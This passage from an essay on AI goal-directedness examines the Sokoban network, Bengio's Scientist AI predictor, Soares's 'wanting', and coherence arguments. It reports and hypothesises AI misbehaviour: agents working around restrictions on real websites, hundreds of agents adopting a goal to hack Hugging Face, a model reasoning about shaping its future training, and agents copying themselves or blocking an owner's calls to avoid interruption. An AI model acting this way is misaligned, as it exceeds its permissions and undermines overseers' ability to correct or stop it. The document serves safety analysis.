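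Rajcic and Søgaard are right that "the goal is cheese" is partly a choice of description. But interventions can establish whether the mouse follows the cheese or the yellow brick, however an observer describes it, and this limits which goals one can reasonably attribute to the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend watching systems act in realistic simulations, which would provide some of the same evidence if the researchers varied the conditions.

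### A plan inside a habit

The Sokoban results show that a network trained only by reward can learn to make explicit plans, even if its builders gave it neither a model of the game nor a way to search it. How a system was built is therefore poor evidence that it acts only from habit, like an animal under model-free control.

The plans come from something very like habits. When an arrow on one square produces an arrow on the next, the network is reacting in a fixed way that it learned in training. This avoids Ryle's regress because the network doesn't need a further plan for how to extend its route.

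The network would probably also fail the animal psychologist's test. If, after training, someone began to penalise it for every box on a target, it could not register the penalty, because it sees only the board and its weights no longer change. It would keep working out routes to an outcome that had become bad. By that test, the network pursues its targets out of habit, even though it makes an explicit plan for every level.

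GPT-OSS-20B is nearly the reverse. The evidence that it stores a plan is weak, but it takes its goal from the prompt, and it usually left the key alone when there was no door to open. Having a plan and having only habits are therefore not opposites, because the first depends on how a system selects its steps and the second on whether it would stop if the outcome lost its value.

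## Whether capable AI systems will pursue goals on their own

People gave GPT-OSS-20B its goal through a prompt and the Sokoban network its goal through rewards they had chosen. Neither case shows whether a sufficiently capable AI system would start to pursue outcomes that nobody had assigned to it. Some writers think it would not, because a system can have knowledge without acting on it, much as a rat can know a maze and stay where it is. Others think that a system can hardly become very capable without acquiring goals.

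### Intelligence without agency

In *It's not Intelligence*, a 2016 post on the blog Conscious Entities, Peter Hankins responded to a talk by the writer Sam Harris. Harris had argued that AI will keep improving until it overtakes people, who might then matter to it about as much as ants matter to a property developer. Hankins objected that Harris treated intelligence as one quantity when he was talking about three. Computation is the ability to manipulate numbers by rules, inventiveness is whatever lets people design better machines, and agency is what makes something an agent. Hankins argued that AI systems would need "desires, plans, and intentions" to take over, and that faster computation would not give them any of these.

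He added that these qualities can exist separately. If machines without agency can provide enormous speed, people can use those machines too, so a rebellious AI would have no natural advantage over people.

Experiments on animals support the idea that a creature can have knowledge without a drive to act on it. Robinson and colleagues' mice learned where the food was but did not head for it until they had dopamine. However, knowledge and the drive to act may still usually occur together. Hankins thought that AI had made no progress towards real agency, but developers have since worked hard to build agents. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes how the first chatbots answered a prompt and stopped, while their successors browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. One of Hankins's readers had already suggested why developers would want such systems. A good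 AI librarian has to seek out valuable knowledge and avoid trivia, so anyone who wants useful work from AI has a reason to give it something like desires.

### A predictor with no stake in its answers

If knowledge and agency are separable, developers could try to build a system that has knowledge but no agency. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and other colleagues, proposes this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The paper defines agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. An agent in this sense needs goals, ways of acting, and enough knowledge to tell which actions will achieve the goals. Bengio and colleagues describe several ways to make an agent less dangerous, such as restricting its knowledge to one field, limiting the actions it can take, or preventing it from planning far ahead, but these also make it less useful. Their main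 proposal is to keep the knowledge and leave out the goals, which would produce a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and estimates probabilities.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works out the central part of this design. Given a statement and some context, the predictor returns the probability that the statement is true. It should learn about people's goals without adopting them, which is difficult if it is trained on text that people wrote.

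Suppose the training text includes a story in which a robot says it would do anything to avoid being switched off. An ordinary language model learns to continue such text, and so to write as the robot would. In the 2026 design, software first turns the robot's statement into a record of who published it and when. The predictor then has to explain why someone wrote it. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to treat the robot's wish as evidence about the author rather than learn to write as if it had the wish itself.

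They handle claims of fact in the same way. If a company wrote that its bridge is safe, the predictor has to include "the bridge is safe" among the possible explanations of why the company wrote it. A user can then ask how likely the bridge is to be safe, which may be very different from how likely a company is to say so.

Training must also follow a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, under which the effects of the predictor's answers may not influence which predictor the training produces. The developers fix the data in advance, and they may not choose between two versions by seeing which one did better after release. They can use records of the answers' effects only in the data for a later training run.

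Forecasts that affect their own outcomes show why the rule is needed. If a published forecast gives a bank a 5% chance of collapse, depositors may stay calm and the bank may survive. If the forecast is 90%, they may all withdraw their money and the bank may fail. Either forecast would seem good in hindsight. A system that learned from how its published forecasts turned out could come to favour forecasts that make the world easier to predict, a goal nobody intended. In the 2026 design, the predictor only estimates what would follow from publishing each forecast. The scaffold, the ordinary program code around the predictor, chooses which one to publish, using criteria that people can inspect.

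The scaffold also uses the predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer or taking an action, it estimates how much doing so would raise the risk of a specified harm compared with not doing so. It measures this increase in log-odds, ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability of the harm. If *p* is 0.1% when the system withholds an answer and 1% when it gives one, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the answer.

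The design relies on the gap between knowledge and action. The predictor might contain all the knowledge needed to empty someone's bank account, but nothing in it is supposed to favour an empty account over a full one. Any agency the system has should be in the scaffold, whose code a programmer can read.

### What Bengio and colleagues prove

Training might still produce a predictor that steers events by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it would cause a specified harm with more than a set probability, even behind the guardrail. They prove that at every step of training,

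probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The definition of *R* groups all the predictors that training could start from into bands by their distance from the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and *C* is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion, the limit on the probability would be 1, so the theorem would not restrict it at all.

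The bands are sensible because they limit the comparison to predictors that are about equally good. Nearly all random networks are useless, so finding few dangerous ones among them would not be very reassuring about a network that had learned a great deal.

Bengio and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that *C* and *R* are small. They argue that *R* is small because the harms they have in mind would require a predictor to underestimate the danger in many separate answers, in ways that fit together, and few predictors would do that by chance. They argue that *C* is small because training ignores consequences, so it does not directly favor a dangerous predictor over a harmless one that is equally accurate.

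The argument about *C* is fairly convincing because it removes the most obvious way for training to select a goal. The argument about *R* is less secure. A random network could hardly carry out a complicated scheme, but a very accurate predictor has to model people who do, and it is much harder to guess how many such predictors would also pursue goals of their own. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal, wherever it came from, would have to distort many answers and so reduce accuracy. That is true if training includes enough questions whose answers the goal would distort.

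They also leave parts of the problem open. They state what the software that rewrites the training text must achieve, without supplying a finished method. They exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. The last exclusion is large because someone who wants an agent could connect an honest predictor to a scaffold that pursues a goal.

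### Wanting as steering

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that capability and goals are much harder to separate. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he says that a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

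Soares argues that long tasks require this kind of wanting. In a large engineering project, nobody can list every problem beforehand. A supplier may go bankrupt, or a part that worked in the laboratory may crack in the cold. To finish the project, a system has to notice each problem, find a way around it and keep working towards the same target. So Soares expects AI systems to show more wanting as they get better at long tasks, and he regards this as almost a tautology.

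If we define goals by behaviour, capable AI systems will pursue them almost by definition. But we can't infer from this how far those goals extend. A chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, yet it does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board.

AI systems were poor at long tasks when Soares wrote, but they have since improved. Levine describes a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For software tasks, it rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026. A system could hardly complete tasks that long without recovering from setbacks, so today's agents have more of what Soares called wanting.

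*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) treats persistence, dexterity and adaptability as abilities that long tasks depend on, and tests them with simple exercises. Scores on one adaptability exercise had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, though general improvements in AI could have raised both. The result also doesn't show whether a system that adapts well has any goal beyond the task.

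One reply to Soares is that a whole system can want something although no part of it does. For example, a program might repeatedly ask a language model which action would do most to get a piano from Leeds to Lisbon, and then carry out the answer. If the ferry company cancels the crossing, the model suggests driving through France. In Soares's sense, the whole system wants the piano in Lisbon. But the model itself doesn't favour Lisbon, because it would help just as readily if someone edited the question to ask how to keep the piano in Leeds.

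This is a good reply to the claim that a capable model must have wants of its own. It also suggests that people can control what the system pursues by editing the question, but it is less reassuring about the system as a whole. Suppose the owner is about to cancel the move, and the correct answer to the question is to block her calls to the removal firm. A scaffold that carries out every answer will block them, even though neither the model nor the code has a goal of avoiding interruption. A guardrail like the one Bengio and colleagues propose would have to catch that answer.

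Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system that does well at a training target need not want that target. An alien observer might have thought early humans wanted as many descendants as possible, until people invented birth control. Soares thinks that an AI's ends would probably be a similar mix of things that accompanied success in training, and that the AI would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

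A critical review that appears with Soares's post points out that this need not happen, because an AI might want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and the second want could win when the two conflict. The reviewer also noticed that people who worry about AI were relieved that language models did not pursue long projects on their own, while investors saw this as a problem to fix.

### Coherence and the twitching robot

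Another argument is meant to show that rationality leads to goals. Suppose that someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for any swap she prefers. If she starts with an apple, she will pay to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple, which leaves her with the same fruit as before and three pennies fewer.

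John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions, one of which rules out circular preferences like these. People have used arguments of this type, called coherence arguments, to conclude that a very intelligent system must maximise expected utility, because it would not let anyone exploit it so easily, and that it must therefore pursue goals.

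The AI researcher Rohin Shah rejected the last step. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he pointed out that one can write a utility function to fit any behaviour. The function gives 1 whenever the system does what it would in fact do in that situation, and 0 whenever it does anything else. A robot that only twitches, first left, then left again, then right, scores 3, and any other series of three twitches scores at most 2. The robot maximises this function perfectly, but it is not trying to achieve anything.

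A twitching robot doesn't seem intelligent, so Shah added the case of an agent that knows how the world will develop and how to change it, but whose knowledge has no effect on what it does. Shah argued that the theory of rational choice does not exclude such an agent, which is like Guthrie's rat buried in thought. He agreed that nobody would build one, but that reflects what people choose to build rather than what intelligence requires. He also thought that a system with an explicitly stored utility function would usually pursue goals, because the function would have to be fairly simple to be stored that way.

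Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted that every object maximises some utility function, but argued that anything worth modelling as a maximiser will at least seem goal-directed in its behaviour. This seems right, because someone must already know a twitching robot's movements to write down the function they maximise, so the function does not help predict them. By contrast, someone who knows that a chess program is trying to give checkmate can predict a good deal about games it has not yet played.

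In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace agreed that an agent could be coherent without seeming goal-directed, but argued that coherence can still make goal-directed behaviour more likely. She also argued that a system's coherence depends on the preferences it really has, not on whether an observer can invent some that fit its behaviour.

In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for evenings only, when the original $5 membership offered more. An observer could suppose that the program wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants to save its owner money, then the program, its owner and its developer all have a reason to change how it makes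 decisions. Competition with more consistent programs could also push it to change.

Grace expected that these pressures would usually produce a less wasteful version of the original system. If a program is inconsistent about how many blue balls a red ball is worth, it will probably settle on one exchange rate, and is very unlikely to start twitching instead. A system that works for an outcome on some days and against it on others will achieve little, so becoming more coherent should generally make it pursue its ends more effectively.

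Grace conceded that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, and that the arguments may not apply to something that has no preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) also accepts that coherence does not logically require goals. So Shah and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. A system that only predicts can make its probabilities consistent without preferring any outcome to another. But if a system has learned to earn money or win points, it already has something like preferences, and pressure towards coherence could sharpen them.

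### How AI systems get from knowing to acting

Hankins and Shah are right that intelligence does not by itself guarantee goals, but intelligent systems may still have them. A car with a full tank will not drive off by itself, but people drive cars all the time. Similarly, a capable system will act only if something other than its knowledge leads it to, and developers and users now provide this in several ways.

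The simplest is an instruction, like the prompt that GPT-OSS-20B followed. A model that only produces text responds to an instruction with more text, so someone usually has to add a scaffold. The scaffold turns the text into actions, returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next step. As in the piano case, a model that would otherwise have stopped after one answer can then keep working towards something for days.

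Reinforcement learning can give the model itself a tendency to pursue certain outcomes. Training scores the model's behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Levine, this is the main technique for training AI agents, but the resulting agent often does not adopt the score as its goal, especially in conditions unlike those of its training. For example, an agent trained in mazes where the exit was always next to a green door might have learned to find exits or to find green doors. Its behaviour in training would be the same in either case. Bengio and colleagues call the unwanted result goal misgeneralisation and point out that it can happen even when the developers have specified the goal perfectly.

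A model can also pick up goal-directed behaviour by imitating people, without any reward, because human writing is full of people who want things and try to get them. If a model is continuing an email exchange in which an employee has just heard that she will lose her job, it will probably have her argue, plead or look for an ally. That text is only a prediction of what she would write. But if the model writes a similar plea as an office assistant that is about to be replaced, and a scaffold sends whatever it writes, the email goes out, even if nobody decided that the assistant should want to keep its job.

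The 2026 predictor is meant to block the last two routes, since it doesn't learn from the consequences of its answers or by producing human text. Its designers deliberately left the first two routes open and put any agency the system needs into the scaffold.

### Given, derived and originated ends

"Pursuing goals on its own" can mean three things, and the evidence for each differs. A system may work without supervision towards a goal that someone gave it. It may derive subgoals because they help it reach that goal. Or it may originate a goal that nobody assigned and that does not serve any assigned goal. Such a goal still has causes, such as the system's training.

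The table shows how these might look in an agent that has the task of repairing a shop's website.

| Kind of end | Example | If the agent no longer has the repair as a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Given | getting the website working | it stops work on the website |
| Derived | getting an administrator's password that the repair requires | it stops trying to get the password |
| Originated | keeping a copy of itself on the server, which the repair does not require | it goes on trying to keep the copy |

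The last column works like the devaluation test for rats. GPT-OSS-20B's habit of collecting useless keys is a small example of a goal that persisted when it no longer served a purpose. Nobody had told the model to value keys, and its prompt gave it no reason to.

An AI system given a harmless goal can still adopt dangerous subgoals. Bengio and colleagues argue that self-preservation and the pursuit of power are likely to emerge as subgoals whatever the original goal is, because an agent that has been switched off or has no resources can achieve very little. An agent could therefore resist its owner without having formed any goal of its own, so resistance is weak evidence of such a goal unless an experimenter has first ruled out that resisting helped with the assigned task.

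AI agents in use pursue goals that people give them, often for a long time. They also accept goals from other machines. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after another AI agent, not a human, gave them that goal. That agent may have derived the goal from some task. If so, a harmful goal spread to hundreds of systems even though no person had asked for it and perhaps no system had originated it.

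Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The models seem to have been pursuing derived ends, because getting around a restriction can often help an agent finish its task. This behavior fits Soares's description of a system that treats whatever is in its way as an obstacle, but it doesn't show that the models had any goals beyond their tasks.

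In the same month, the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its behaviour in training will shape future models. Because this reasoning was unprompted, it comes closer to a goal that the model originated. But the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, so its own goal may have come from that belief. Reasoning about an outcome also falls short of acting to bring it about. Still, a model that reasoned this way about a goal its developers did not want would be harder to correct.

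There is therefore much stronger evidence that AI agents derive subgoals nobody intended than that they form final goals of their own. This is only partly reassuring, because derived subgoals are enough to cause harm.

### Whether the intentions have to be real

Some philosophers would object to describing current AI systems as having ends, on the grounds that these systems do not really intend anything. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic from derived intentionality. When a woman sees a dog in the yard and thinks that there is a dog there, her thought has intrinsic intentionality because it means something to her. A thermometer's reading of 22°C has derived intentionality, since it is about the temperature only because people read it that way. Keshet argues that the outputs of language models are like the thermometer's reading.

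Keshet argues that an agent is morally responsible for an action only if it is committed to that action, which requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard the action as its own. Keshet denies that language models have either. At each step, a model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a program usually picks one at random in proportion to them. If the model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, it may answer yes today and no tomorrow. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because picking an answer at random does not commit the model to it. A model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in the next, without treating either view as binding.

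The point about randomness is surely correct but not decisive, since one could remove the randomness by always choosing the most likely word. The argument depends mainly on the claim that statistical prediction cannot involve reasons that the system recognises as its own. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical, so it would help to know which physical feature brains have and these models lack. Keshet suggests contact with the world through the senses and experience, and thinks that models which also process images and sound still have too little of it. Models might gain more of this contact as they improve, so its absence is an uncertain basis for a claim about such systems in general.

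Even if Keshet is right, and an agent that sends a fraudulent email has no intention in action, in Searle's terms, its victim would lose just as much money. When Hankins wrote in 2016 that computers can only imitate agency, one of his readers made the same point, replying that an imitation is all an AI needs to be a threat. Hankins agreed that a machine can be a threat without intentions, but found imitation much less frightening. He compared it to the behaviour of ants, which looks purposeful but would not get them far against a human city, and he thought that a self-driving car would never really come up with new plans.

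This prediction about what machines can do has not held up well. Agents that complete sixteen hours' worth of software work have to revise their approach when it fails, whether or not we call the result a real plan. Levine thinks a calculator has no goals and only its user does. But when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even the person who runs it asks what it was trying to do, because the answer helps predict what it will do next.

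Keshet would call this only a useful way of speaking. That may be enough for preventing harm. Whether the intentions are real matters more for deciding who is to blame afterwards, and Keshet holds that the responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems. If an agent empties the wrong bank account, they cannot excuse themselves by saying the agent chose to do it.
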